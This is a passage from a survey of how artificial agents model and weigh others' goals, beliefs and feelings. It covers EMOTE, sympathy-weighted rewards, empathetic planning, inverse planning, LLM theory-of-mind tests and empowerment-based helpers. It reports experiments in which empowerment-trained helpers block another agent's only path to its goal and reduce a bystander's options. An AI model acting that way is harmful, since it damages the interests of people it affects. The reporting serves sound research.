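SOM infers the partner's goal but not the partner's beliefs. Both players see the whole grid, so the agent takes its partner's viewpoint by swapping the two position markers. When the agent simulates its partner, it inputs its own true goal as the partner's estimate of that goal. This assumes the partner already knows the agent's goal, which is usually false because the partner is also guessing.

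The method also needs the other's goal to be on a list of goals the agent has practised. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that many environments provide no such list, and that the best way to represent an intention depends on the task. Predicting the next move helps in rock-paper-scissors, while predicting later positions helps more in chess. Their system trains four networks, which predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how much to use each one. The combination matched or beat existing methods in tests that included poker and simulated football.

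This removes the list but makes empathy harder to build. The system learns the mixture that earns the agent the most reward, so it represents the other only as far as the other affects the agent. Its output is a string of numbers that need not correspond to anything the other wants, and a designer could not easily give weight to it in the agent's choices. A purpose-built model may also be unnecessary in some cases. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that networks with a memory can come to model their partners when the task calls for it.

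### Redrawing the scene

An agent that has only ever collected one colour of pellet has no second goal to try out. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) keeps the agent's goal and changes the scene instead. It compares this to a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. This person can make sense of someone else's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that the other person is eating chocolate.

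EMOTE involves a learning agent and another agent that follows a fixed policy. The learning agent trains its own value function Q in the usual way. A second network, the Imagination Network, takes the state as the other agent sees it, s, and produces a redrawn version, s_e, which Senadeera and colleagues call the empathetic state. A copy of the learning agent's Q then evaluates the redrawn version, and the result serves as the estimate of the other's values:

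Q̂_other(s, a) = Q_own(s_e, a)

In one example, Agent 1 wants green pellets and Agent 2 wants red ones. Agent 2 has a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, and moves left. Agent 1 would have moved down from the same square. After training, the Imagination Network swaps the two colours, so a green pellet appears on the left. Agent 1's own Q-function then ranks moving left highest, which matches Agent 2's move.

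The learning agent can then work out a reward by subtracting the value of the next position from the value of the move:

R̂_other(s, a) = Q̂_other(s, a) − γ · max Q̂_other(s′, a′)

If a green pellet is worth 10 to Agent 1 and we ignore the penalty for taking steps, moving left in the redrawn scene is worth 10. After that move, only the real green pellet remains. The network redraws it as red, so the next position is worth nothing to Agent 1. The inferred reward for Agent 2's red pellet is therefore 10 − 0 = 10.

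Training changes only the Imagination Network, using a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − δ) · CE(a, π_own(s_e)) + δ · |s − s_e|

The first part is the cross-entropy between the other's actual move, a, and the moves that the learning agent's own values favour in the redrawn scene. It falls when the learning agent would make the same move in that scene. The second part measures how much the redrawn scene differs from the original. Together they favour the smallest change to the scene that explains the other's behaviour.

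The parameter δ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between matching the scene and producing the right move. At 1, the network would copy the scene, and the agent would again judge by its own values, as Empathic DQN does. At 0, any picture that produced the right move would be acceptable, even one that looked nothing like the room. High values worked best in practice because they kept walls and floors in place.

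### The sympathetic reward

EMOTE only estimates what the other agent wants. To make the learning agent act on the estimate, Senadeera and colleagues placed EMOTE inside an earlier framework, which Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) had set out in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. That framework trains the agent on a mixture of two rewards:

R_symp = (1 − λ) · R_own + λ · L · R̂_other

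The original formula uses a selfishness parameter equal to 1 − λ. The factor L rescales the other's inferred rewards so that their absolute values have the same sum as those of the agent's own rewards.

The weight λ changes from one action to the next. After each action, the program compares the other agent's prospects in the new state with the learning agent's own. It divides the difference by the largest such gap that any available action could have produced, which gives a number ρ between −1 and 1. The weight is then

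λ = 1 − sigmoid(c · ρ)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c controls how sharply λ reacts. If both agents' prospects are equally good, λ is 0.5. With c = 1, λ rises to 0.73 when the other is much worse off and falls to 0.27 when the other is much better off. The rule is meant to stop the agent from sacrificing itself, for example by letting a predator eat it because the predator would benefit.

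The 2022 experiments included a version of Pacman with one ghost, which chased Pacman 80 per cent of the time and otherwise moved at random. Pacman gained 50 points for harming the ghost after eating a power pellet and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. In the smallest maze, the average λ was 0.73 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.14 for actions that got Pacman killed. The second figure is lower than the formula should allow at c = 1, which suggests that the network predicting the next states was inaccurate in those cases. The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always keeping away from the ghost is an easier policy to learn.

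The weak point was the inferred reward. An existing inverse reinforcement learning method estimated that the ghost lost 290 when harmed, which is plausible. But it also estimated that the ghost lost 257 by taking an ordinary step and gained only 28 by killing Pacman, its main aim. Rescaling could not fix this, because it sets the total reward without changing the proportions. In a grid game where the learning agent could open a door for the other agent, the same method inferred a reward of 10.8 for the open door in one layout and −2.3 in another, where the other agent often reached the pellet behind the door only much later.

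EMOTE takes its estimates from the learning agent's own value function, so they are on roughly the same scale from the start. In the 2024 conference version of *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues tested it in four small grid games. In two, the learning agent could open a door for the other agent at a small loss to itself. In the other two, each agent could sometimes harm the other, and the learning agent earned a reward for doing so. The table shows how often the learning agent opened the door or did harm. Where an entry has two figures, the first is for the version of EMOTE that redraws the scene cell by cell and the second is for the version that redraws the whole image. The last column shows results with the Imagination Network replaced by a hand-written rule that swaps the pellet colours and hides the button that opens the door or allows harm.

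| Game | Selfish | Sympathy, earlier inference | Sympathy, EMOTE | Sympathy, hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opened (other agent shut in) | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Door opened (one pellet shut away) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Harm done (both collect pellets) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Harm done (other only attacks) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.03 |

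EMOTE helped most where the earlier inference had failed. In the last game, being considerate lowered the learning agent's own win rate, from 0.73 when it was selfish to 0.44 and 0.47 with EMOTE.

In a further game with two other agents, the cell-by-cell version of EMOTE did only slightly better than one of the older inference methods. A selfish learning agent ate an average of 2.38 and 1.66 of the others' pellets, compared with 1.88 and 1.25 for EMOTE and 1.90 and 1.26 for the older method. The stronger arguments for EMOTE are therefore its steadier reward estimates and the fact that a person can look at the pictures.

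In the redrawn images, the network usually replaced the other's pellets with the learning agent's own kind and the learning agent's pellets with bare floor. In the harm games, it also learned to reverse a variable that no image shows, which records whether the button is active and so who can harm whom. This reversal in effect matched the other's danger to the learning agent's own. The redrawn value averaged about 0.8 when the true value was 0, and about 0.2 when it was 1.

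When a pellet lay behind the door, the network sometimes mistakenly redrew the button in front of the door as a pellet. The other agent could not use the button and was only heading for the door, but it would have taken the same steps if it had wanted the button.

### Where the analogy runs out

EMOTE captures the other agent's goal. It also captures part of that agent's viewpoint, because it starts from what that agent can see around itself. It assumes that the learning agent has something it values about as much as each thing the other values. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when the other has richer goals than the learning agent, or goals of a different kind. For example, an agent that only collects things has nothing in its experience that corresponds to another's interest in exploring. EMOTE also needs a separate Imagination Network for each additional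 agent.

The assumption also affects how strong the inferred desire is. Senadeera and colleagues count it as an advantage that EMOTE arrives at a single reward function, since many would fit the same behaviour. But EMOTE takes the strength of the desire from the learning agent. An agent that slightly prefers red pellets and one that badly needs them may take the same path, and EMOTE would then score a red pellet at about 10 for both. The difference in need matters when the score is used to decide whose interests give way.

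Differing beliefs pose a separate problem from differing goals. If the other agent walks to an empty corner because it wrongly thinks there is a pellet there, EMOTE can explain this only by imagining something valuable in the corner. It would then infer that reaching the corner is rewarding, and a considerate agent might help the other reach it.

### Planning from someone else's beliefs

*Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019) starts with differences in belief. In its main example, Alice has panic disorder and avoids crowded places. She walks to work because she believes the buses are crowded, but her virtual assistant knows of a nearly empty bus on a similar route.

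The assistant stores what it knows in epistemic logic, a formal language with an operator for belief. Writing B_Alice(p) for "Alice believes p", it can hold both of these at once:

¬crowded(bus)

B_Alice(crowded(bus))

To reason as Alice, the assistant performs a projection: it keeps the statements about what Alice believes, removes the operator B_Alice from the front of each, and treats what remains as the facts. In the projected world, the bus is crowded. The assistant does the same for Alice's beliefs about actions, including their requirements and effects. It can then run an ordinary planner, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions leading to a goal. For Alice's goal of getting to work, the planner returns walking, the plan she would make herself.

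Shvo and McIlraith use this to define how much empathy is enough. The assistant is sufficiently empathetic for a task if the best plans it finds in the projected world are exactly those the person would find. In Alice's case, it only needs to know what affects her plans for getting to work.

The assistant then adds its own knowledge and makes a plan. The bus is now the better option, but Alice will not board a bus she believes is crowded, so the plan has to begin by correcting that belief and telling her the bus is nearly empty.

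Another example shows why beliefs matter for working out goals. Alice is on an uptown bus that she thinks is going downtown. A program that inferred her goal from her movements alone would conclude that she wanted to go uptown. The assistant knows about her mistake and suggests that she change buses.

The model represents feelings only as plan costs. In one scenario, Alice is speaking too softly for her grandmother, who is ashamed to ask people to speak up. A plan in which the grandmother asks therefore has a higher cost than one in which the assistant sends Alice a discreet message.

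To see how people would judge such advice, Shvo and McIlraith gave 40 participants twelve written scenarios with suggestions that a planner had generated. Nine came from the empathetic assistant. The other three came from a "sympathetic" one, which assumed that Alice shared its own model of the world and, for example, sent her to the crowded bus. ("Sympathetic" has a different meaning here than in "sympathetic reward", which does use an estimate of what the other wants.) Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the assistant had taken Alice's perspective. The empathetic assistant averaged 4.21 and the sympathetic one 1.72, a statistically significant difference.

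The study shows that people notice when advice ignores what someone believes or fears, but it is weak evidence that a machine can find these things out. The researchers wrote Alice's goal, beliefs and preferences into each scenario, and the assistant had all the relevant facts. The assistant it was compared with was also easy to beat, since few people would think an assistant had taken Alice's perspective after it recommended a crowded bus.

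Shvo and McIlraith's method allows the other to differ in beliefs, goals and preferences, which is more than SOM or EMOTE allows. But it still assumes that the other reasons like the agent. Its logic treats Alice as believing everything that follows from her beliefs, and the planner assumes that she finds the best available plan. A real person might know that a bus runs on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and still not think of taking it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the planner Shvo and McIlraith used translates statements about beliefs into ordinary facts, whose number grows exponentially.

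Later systems have focused on which false beliefs to correct. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a robot that keeps its own beliefs separate from its estimate of a human partner's. The robot communicates to correct false beliefs that are relevant to the shared task, and may leave others uncorrected. The planner assumes that the robot's estimate of the person's beliefs is correct.

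*MindHelper* (2026) considers the same problem for a robot watching a changing scene. In one example, David is looking for an apple in the wrong place. The robot stays silent while his mistake is harmless, but once it stops him from finding the apple, the robot fetches the apple from the refrigerator and gives it to him. The robot has to infer David's false belief from what it sees, which Shvo and McIlraith's assistant did not have to do, and then judge whether that belief is keeping him from his goal.

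### Finding the agents in the first place

In all of these systems, the other agent is identified in advance. SOM and EMOTE receive a record of the other agent's moves, and the planner's files include Alice's name. A robot in an unfamiliar room would first have to work out which moving things have goals.

*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) proposes an answer based on compression. An agent can describe its history as the product of chance and its own actions, or it can suppose that a second agent was also acting. The second description is longer at first because it has to specify the other agent's rewards and way of learning. If another agent is present, the description saves space with every step it explains. In simulations, the two-agent description became shorter once the history was long enough. Potapov and Rodionov supplied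 the correct form of the second agent, so they showed that the history contained the necessary evidence, but did not show that a program could discover the second agent from it.

They also suggested a way for the first agent to learn the second agent's values without seeing its actions. The first agent repeats one action in a given state for a while and counts how often that state comes up again. If the second agent finds the result rewarding, it will tend to return to that state. When the first agent added these counts to its own reward, the second agent did almost as well as when the first agent could read the second's rewards directly.

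Kuhn and colleagues look for agents by using the observer's own trained networks. Something counts as an agent, on this approach, if the observer can predict it by adjusting its model of itself. The system makes each prediction in four steps:

1. It encodes the current grid as the supposed agent might perceive it, giving a state s.
2. For each possible action a, it predicts the next state s′, using its own knowledge of what actions do.
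3. It scores those next states with a value network and turns the scores into a probability P(a) for each action.
4. It combines the predictions, weighting each by the probability of its action.

The prediction is p*(s′ | s) = Σ P(a) · q(s′ | s, a), where q models the effects of actions. The main part of the loss measures the gap between this prediction and what the observer sees. A second part penalises spreading probability evenly over the actions, because the system could otherwise make vague predictions without favouring any action. The remaining parts penalise departures from the observer's original networks.

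In the edge game on the 15-by-15 grid, the observer learned to imitate the agent it had watched. It had to ignore the randomly moving decoy to do this, because no set of values explains a random walk.

Kuhn and colleagues measured this success only through imitation. The system never labels anything as an agent, so the result does not show how often it would mistake an object for one. A random walk is also the easiest kind of decoy to reject. Kuhn and colleagues open the paper by asking whether an apple wanted to fall off the table, but their experiment does not settle that kind of case. An object sliding steadily towards the lower-left edge would look much like the agent in the edge game, and the system might well infer that it wanted to get there.

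The approach recovers something like the other agent's goal, as a value network. In principle the first step could also capture a different viewpoint, but the grid was fully visible, so the agents' viewpoints did not differ. Kuhn and colleagues have not tested the approach with several real agents at once, or with agents whose design differs from the observer's. The lack of tests with differently designed agents matters more here than it would for SOM or EMOTE, which misjudge what an agent wants if it is too unlike the learner. An observer that recognises agents only by their resemblance to itself could miss such an agent altogether, and would then give its interests no weight.

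## Predicting what another will do and simulating what they want

An observer that adjusts a copy of itself until the copy predicts another agent's moves has learned to forecast that agent, but it may still not know what the agent wants, and it may have no reason to care whether the agent gets it. Forecasting actions means giving a probability to each thing the other might do next. Representing preferences means estimating how good each outcome would be for the other, in a form that still applies when circumstances change. Valuing the other's satisfaction means giving that estimate weight in one's own choices. An agent could know both the other's policy and its reward function and still give the other's outcomes no weight (λ = 0).

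### The café that moved

Suppose a woman leaves her building on 20 mornings and turns left every time. A café is one block to the left, but she could also reach it by turning right and walking four blocks around.

An action model just counts her turns. If it adds one imaginary turn each way, so that it is never certain, it puts the probability of another left turn at 21/22, or about 0.95. A preference model supposes that coffee is worth 5 to her and that each block costs her 1, so turning left is worth 4 and turning right is worth 1. It also assumes that she usually, but not always, takes the better option:

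P(left) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95

The full record of 20 left turns has a probability of nearly 0.4 under each model, so it is almost no help in choosing between them.

Now the café moves to a spot one block away on the right, and she knows it. The two values swap, so the preference model lowers the probability of a left turn to 0.05, while the action model keeps it at 0.95. She would have to turn right 21 times before the action model gave a right turn the higher probability.

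The models also imply different ways to help her. Suppose it is raining, and a neighbour can wait at one corner with an umbrella, which is worth 0.5 to her if she comes that way. Under the preference model, waiting on the right is worth 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, to her, and waiting on the left is worth about 0.02. Under the action model, the neighbour would wait on the left.

A neighbour who knows the right corner will wait there only if λ, the weight on the other person's interests, is high enough. If waiting lowers the neighbour's utility by 0.2, it is worthwhile only when λ × 0.48 is more than (1 − λ) × 0.2, which requires a λ of about 0.3 or higher. A neighbour with a lower λ would stay home, much as the selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma learned to predict their opponents' moves without cooperating much more.

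The example somewhat understates what action models can do. If the café had moved often in the past, a model that took its location as an input could have learned to predict the right turn without representing coffee at all. A correct prediction after a change is therefore stronger evidence that a system represents preferences when its training included nothing like that change.

### Inverse planning

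The preference model above started with the woman's wants and worked out her actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other by running this calculation backwards. The observer considers several possible goals, works out how someone with each goal would act, and favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. By Bayes' rule,

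P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

where the last term is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand. A common way to fill in the middle term is to make the probability of an action a in state s proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), with Q calculated for the goal in question. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and the café example used β = 1.

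Suppose there is also a park one block to the left, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to be going there. Twenty left turns leave the odds even, because she would be just as likely to make them for either goal. After the café moves, a single right turn raises the probability that she wants coffee to 0.95. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used an earlier version of the model to infer an agent's goals in a simple animated world and predict from them what the agent would do in new situations.

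An observer can apply the same rule to beliefs. If she turns left after the café has moved, she may want to go to the park, or she may want coffee and not know about the move. If the observer thinks she is equally likely to know or not know, the probabilities are about 0.66 for the park and 0.33 for coffee and a false belief. An observer that left out beliefs would be nearly sure she wanted the park.

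Inferring another agent's goals and beliefs by simulating its planning takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to work out a plan for every combination of goal and belief, and there may be infinitely many. *MindZero* (2026) trains a language model that also handles images to produce likely goals and beliefs directly, with a probability for each, so that an assistant can use them while a person is still acting.

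Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, compare networks that differ much as the two café models do. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, have fixed tastes, and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. One network must first estimate a pedestrian's tastes and beliefs, then predict the destination from those estimates and the path so far. For instance, a pedestrian who used to visit a place often but has not gone lately may think it has closed. A comparison network gets the same training in tastes and beliefs but can predict the destination without using its estimates.

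The two networks predicted destinations about equally well, but only the network required to estimate beliefs and tastes let the researchers edit a belief or taste and see how the predictions changed. Giving a pedestrian different tastes shifted the predictions to places that suited those tastes. Changing the pedestrian's beliefs so that a place was closed reduced the predicted chance of going there, though Doering and colleagues describe the effect as complex. The simulator supplied the correct tastes and beliefs for training, but no record of real people includes these labels.

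### How people learn to forecast someone else's choices

In *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*, Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) tested whether people predict others' decisions by using their own decision process to simulate them. They analysed brain scans and choices from 36 people who did two tasks.

In the first task, participants chose repeatedly between two patterns on a screen. Only one pattern paid out on each trial, and one of them did so 75 per cent of the time. Participants had to learn this by playing. Each pattern also displayed the amount it would pay, which changed at random. In the second task, participants predicted the choices of another player doing the first task, and earned a fixed reward for each correct prediction. After each prediction, they saw what the player had chosen and which pattern had paid out. A reinforcement learning program made the player's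 choices, though participants believed the player was an earlier participant.

A participant could learn from two kinds of surprise:

simulated reward error: δ = r − p

simulated action error: σ = 1 − q

Here r is 1 if the pattern the player chose paid out and 0 otherwise, p is the participant's guess at the player's own estimate of the payout probability, and q is how likely the participant thought the player was to make that choice. The participant then converts the action error to the same scale as p and updates p by adding a fraction of each error.

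Suppose p is 0.6 and the participant gives the player a 0.7 chance of choosing pattern A. The player chooses A and gets no reward. The reward error is −0.6, which lowers the estimate for A. The action error is +0.3, which raises it, because the player evidently rated A higher than the participant had supposed.

A model with both errors fitted the forecasts better than a model with either one alone, and predicted 93 per cent of them correctly. Activity tracked the reward error only in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. The same region tracked participants' reward errors when they played for themselves. Activity tracked the action error higher up and to the side, in the dorsomedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and in several other areas. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that a later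 meta-analysis confirmed that the ventromedial region responds to errors in both one's own rewards and other people's.

People seem to predict another's choices with the same process they use to value their own options, but they also correct their predictions by watching what the other does. Most participants avoided risk when they played for themselves, yet their forecasts matched the choices of a risk-neutral player. In a separate experiment with 22 people, forecasts also followed the choices of a risk-averse player.

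The experiment provides less evidence about how people work out unfamiliar wants. The player wanted as large a payout as possible, as did the participants, who had to learn the player's estimate of the odds, which is closer to a belief than to a preference. Participants also did not need to care how the player did. The ventral striatum, a deeper region that responded to participants' own reward errors, did not respond to the player's. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that it may do so only when the other's outcomes are more personal to the observer.

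### Language models that predict behaviour

Language models learn to predict text, much of it about people acting on what they want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associative theory of mind, a mapping from cues about someone's mental state to their likely behaviour, from causal theory of mind, an understanding that mental states produce behaviour. A model with only the associative kind could predict behaviour well in familiar stories but predict wrongly when the situation changes.

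*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of stories with the same logical structure. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box and a basket 50 steps away, each holding apples, oranges or both. In the other, a character at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, each an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every combination of likes, beliefs and facts in one set has an exact counterpart in the other, so a system that reasons from likes and beliefs should treat both stories in a pair alike.

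GPT-4o's predictions looked sensible within each set, agreeing best with a model that weighed desires, beliefs and costs as people do. The fruit stories were easy, though, since that model chose the nearby box 85 per cent of the time. Across the two sets, GPT-4o's action predictions correlated at only 0.48. When Muchovej and colleagues gave it the character's action, its answers correlated at 0.78 for what the character believed but 0.18 for what the character liked. GPT-4o could therefore make plausible predictions even though its estimates of what people want hardly carried over from fruit to films.

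That result concerns a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) had models act on what they and others knew instead of describing it. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while more recent ones matched people at modeling others. Even the best failed to model themselves unless they could write out their reasoning first. However, Ackerman's tests of modeling others depend on what those others know, while GPT-4o was weak at modeling what others like.

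Conversely, some models can evidently describe a desire correctly but make little use of it when predicting what comes next. *DialToM* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations and found a gap in all of them between inferring speakers' mental states and forecasting how the conversation would continue. Excluding some weak models that did badly at both tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap.

One could also look for the desire inside the model. *CoSToM* (2026) takes a model's internal activations as it reads a conversation, inserts them into a second copy of the same model, and asks the copy what the speakers believe, want and intend. If the copy can answer from the activations alone, they contained that information. Testing whether the original model uses it to predict would require the kind of editing that Doering and colleagues did.

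### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Everything so far assumes that people mostly do what gets them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

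For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. The woman who walks to the café could be any of these:

- someone who wants coffee and is good at getting it
- someone who hates coffee and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her
- someone who wants nothing and walks by habit
- someone who wants, at each corner, to make exactly the turn she makes

All four predict the same steps. Moving the café does not help tell them apart, because a person who hates coffee and always acts against her own goals will follow it to the new location. The earlier test could distinguish wanting coffee from wanting to visit the park only because both hypotheses assumed that she heads for what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. If a helper must allow for every reward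 function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half as large as the worst possible helper's.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not give us a realistic account, because a realistic account is more complicated than any description in the list. It would have to include, for example, how much seeing an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The last two descriptions are close to the simplest possible, since each needs little more than a record of what she does. The coffee-hater is about as simple as the coffee-lover, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns one description into the other.

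Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and stays in against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite desires lead to the same move. Examining how Alice reaches her decision might reveal which desire she has, provided the observer can tell what each part of her brain represents.

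Inverse planning can still be useful despite this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods do well on many well-defined problems, and it is surely safe to assume that someone walking to a café is roughly rational. The assumption is riskier where people make systematic errors. Someone who keeps missing a deadline, for example, may not want to miss it. Asking people what they want helps, but their answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires assumptions about honesty and self-knowledge.

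### Using oneself as the missing assumption

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. One candidate is the assumption that others work the way we do. An observer that uses its own planner as p rules out the coffee-hater, unless the observer also acts against its own goals. Self Other-Modeling relies on this assumption when it interprets a partner's moves.

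An artificial agent is well placed to distinguish its goals from its way of pursuing them, because its designer wrote its reward function and its learning rule separately. People have no such record to consult, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values change even with the order of the questions. A person who introspects to find how they pursue their goals may therefore not find a fixed method.

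There is good evidence that people assume others value options as they do. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, gave participants a bias without their noticing and tested whether it affected their predictions of others. Participants chose between a small sure payment and gambles, with one group seeing mostly good odds and the other mostly poor odds. Medium odds should then look worse to the group used to good odds. When participants later predicted an average person's choices, the group used to poor odds expected more gambling than the other group.

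The bias also affected predictions for someone the researchers described as cautious. It had no detectable effect on predictions for a risk-seeker, which were also unrelated to participants' own taste for risk. Participants' similarity to the cautious person did not fully explain this difference. People seem to use themselves as a model for some others but not for everyone, and it is not yet clear how they decide when to do so.

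An observer that models the other on itself makes the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann require. That assumption may be false, and the gambling experiments show that the observer's own distortions carry over into its model of the other. Watching the other's actions, as Suzuki's participants did, shows the observer that its model is wrong but not which part is wrong. If the woman turns left after the café has moved, the observer could correct its forecast by changing its estimate of what she wants, what she believes, or how carefully she plans.

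The assumption is especially weak for a machine observing a person. A robot that never forgets, and assumes that people don't either, would conclude that someone who forgot their umbrella likes getting wet.

### Keeping the other's options open

A helper might not need to know what someone wants, because most goals are easier to reach for a person who is alive and free to move. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that robots should look after people's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. This proposal shares aims with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, such as protecting humans, but doesn't require the robot to understand human language or conventions.

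Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers on simpler measures of another agent's choice. The most direct is the number of different states the other could reach within n steps. Another is the entropy of the other's future state, which also takes account of how likely each one is:

choice = −Σ P(s) · log₂ P(s)

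If the other agent is equally likely to end up on any of eight squares, the entropy of its final position is 3 bits. If a closed door leaves only two equally likely squares, the entropy is 1 bit. A helper that maximises this entropy has a reason to open the door, whatever is behind it.

In one small grid, the other agent could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch, although nothing in their reward referred to apples. In a foraging game where two agents had to cooperate, the helper did about as well as one that received the other agent's actual reward. In a game of tag, helpers protected a fleeing agent better than helpers that received that agent's reward, perhaps because the choices available to the agent change at every step, while its reward changes only when it is caught.

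This approach can supply something like concern without representing preferences, but it still needs forecasts. In the foraging and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used an even simpler measure, the entropy of the other agent's next move, which they computed directly from that agent's policy. A helper that maximised this entropy would prefer the woman to be undecided, because she scores about 0.29 bits when she turns left with probability 0.95, while someone who stands at the door unable to decide scores 1 bit.

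A more serious failure occurred when the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A dead end offers few next moves, so helpers with a short horizon blocked the entrance and kept the other agent from the only thing it wanted. A longer horizon fixed this in the experiment, but the helper had no way to detect the harm it was doing. People also sometimes want fewer options. Someone who is quitting smoking may want no cigarettes in the house, but a helper that counts options would put them back.

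*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that a related measure helps under certain conditions. Over a long enough horizon, increasing it guarantees the person a minimum average reward, if the person can eventually reach every state and their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Because the average is taken over everything a person might want, the guarantee does not extend to a particular person with specific goals. When a helper can open only one of two doors, counting the options behind each is less useful than knowing which one the person wants to go through.

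Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in grids with movable boxes, and trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over future states. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. It moved boxes out of the user's way, and its objective did not include the effect on the bystander.

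## Sharing the other's feelings

Affective matching requires an observer to enter a state like the other's, not just record it, so the observer needs states of its own that can be better or worse. Designers of on-screen characters and robots have often provided such states by calculating emotions from the agent's goals. A newer approach gives the agent something like a body, with an energy level it must keep within limits.

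### Calculating an emotion from goals

In psychology, appraisal means judging what an event means for one's goals. According to appraisal theories, emotions follow from these judgements, so the same election result can delight one voter and distress another. In 1988 Ortony, Clore and Collins published a version that suits programmers, linking each of 22 emotions to a rule about events, objects or other people. Aylett and Louchart (2008), in *If I were you*, note that the theory was originally meant for reasoning about other people's emotions, but a program can also use it to generate a character's own.

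FAtiMA, the software behind an anti-bullying program for children called FearNot!, scores each event against a character's goals, and the intensity of the resulting emotions helps decide what the character does. A very distressed character cries. An insulted character may deal with its anger by planning to punch the offender or by deciding that the offender is crazy and not worth minding.

Aylett and Louchart made FAtiMA characters take account of others' emotions by running the appraisal a second time, a method they call double appraisal. Louchart, Aylett and Dias (2007), in *Double appraisal for synthetic characters*, had presented it as a basis for cognitive empathy, meaning an understanding of what others think and feel. When a character is about to react to something, the program takes these steps:

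1. The first appraisal produces a list of actions that suit the character's own emotions.
2. The program rewrites each action as an event that happens to the character itself, so "punch him" becomes "someone punches me".
3. It appraises that event with a copy of the character's emotional state. Without the copy, merely imagining the punch would alter the character's actual emotions.
4. It notes the intensity of the strongest emotion, resets the copy and moves on to the next action.
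5. The character performs the action with the highest score.

Suppose an insulted character could walk away, return the insult or throw a punch, and the second appraisal scores these actions 2, 5 and 8. The character throws the punch because it has the highest score. Aylett and Louchart wanted this because they were trying to make characters behave like improvising actors, who look for actions with dramatic effect. A kinder character could use the same scores and walk away. The appraisal estimates how strongly an action would affect someone, and a separate rule determines whether that counts for or against the action.

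In this basic version, the character uses its own goals both times, so it makes the same assumption as a robot that uses its own rewards to judge a cat's position. A second version runs the appraisal in the actual minds of the other characters in the scene, with their goals and current emotions, and scores an action by the strongest emotion it would cause in any of them. This would be impossible with a real person, but Aylett and Louchart used it as a shortcut to find out whether accuracy mattered before building characters that learn about each other by observation.

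They tested both versions on 46 people, using a text story in which five characters with conflicting goals explore an Egyptian pyramid. Some participants read complete stories and others made decisions for one character. Participants ranked the story from the original FAtiMA last for dramatic interest and also gave it the lowest marks. The two versions of double appraisal did not clearly differ. Aylett and Louchart conclude that the benefit came almost entirely from considering the effect on others at all, and that accuracy about particular individuals mattered much less.

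This is weak evidence about empathy. The test covered one short scene, and the difference in marks was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Participants also judged how interesting the stories were, which is a poor measure of empathy because a character who badly misjudges someone's feelings can make a story more interesting.

### Catching an emotion from a face

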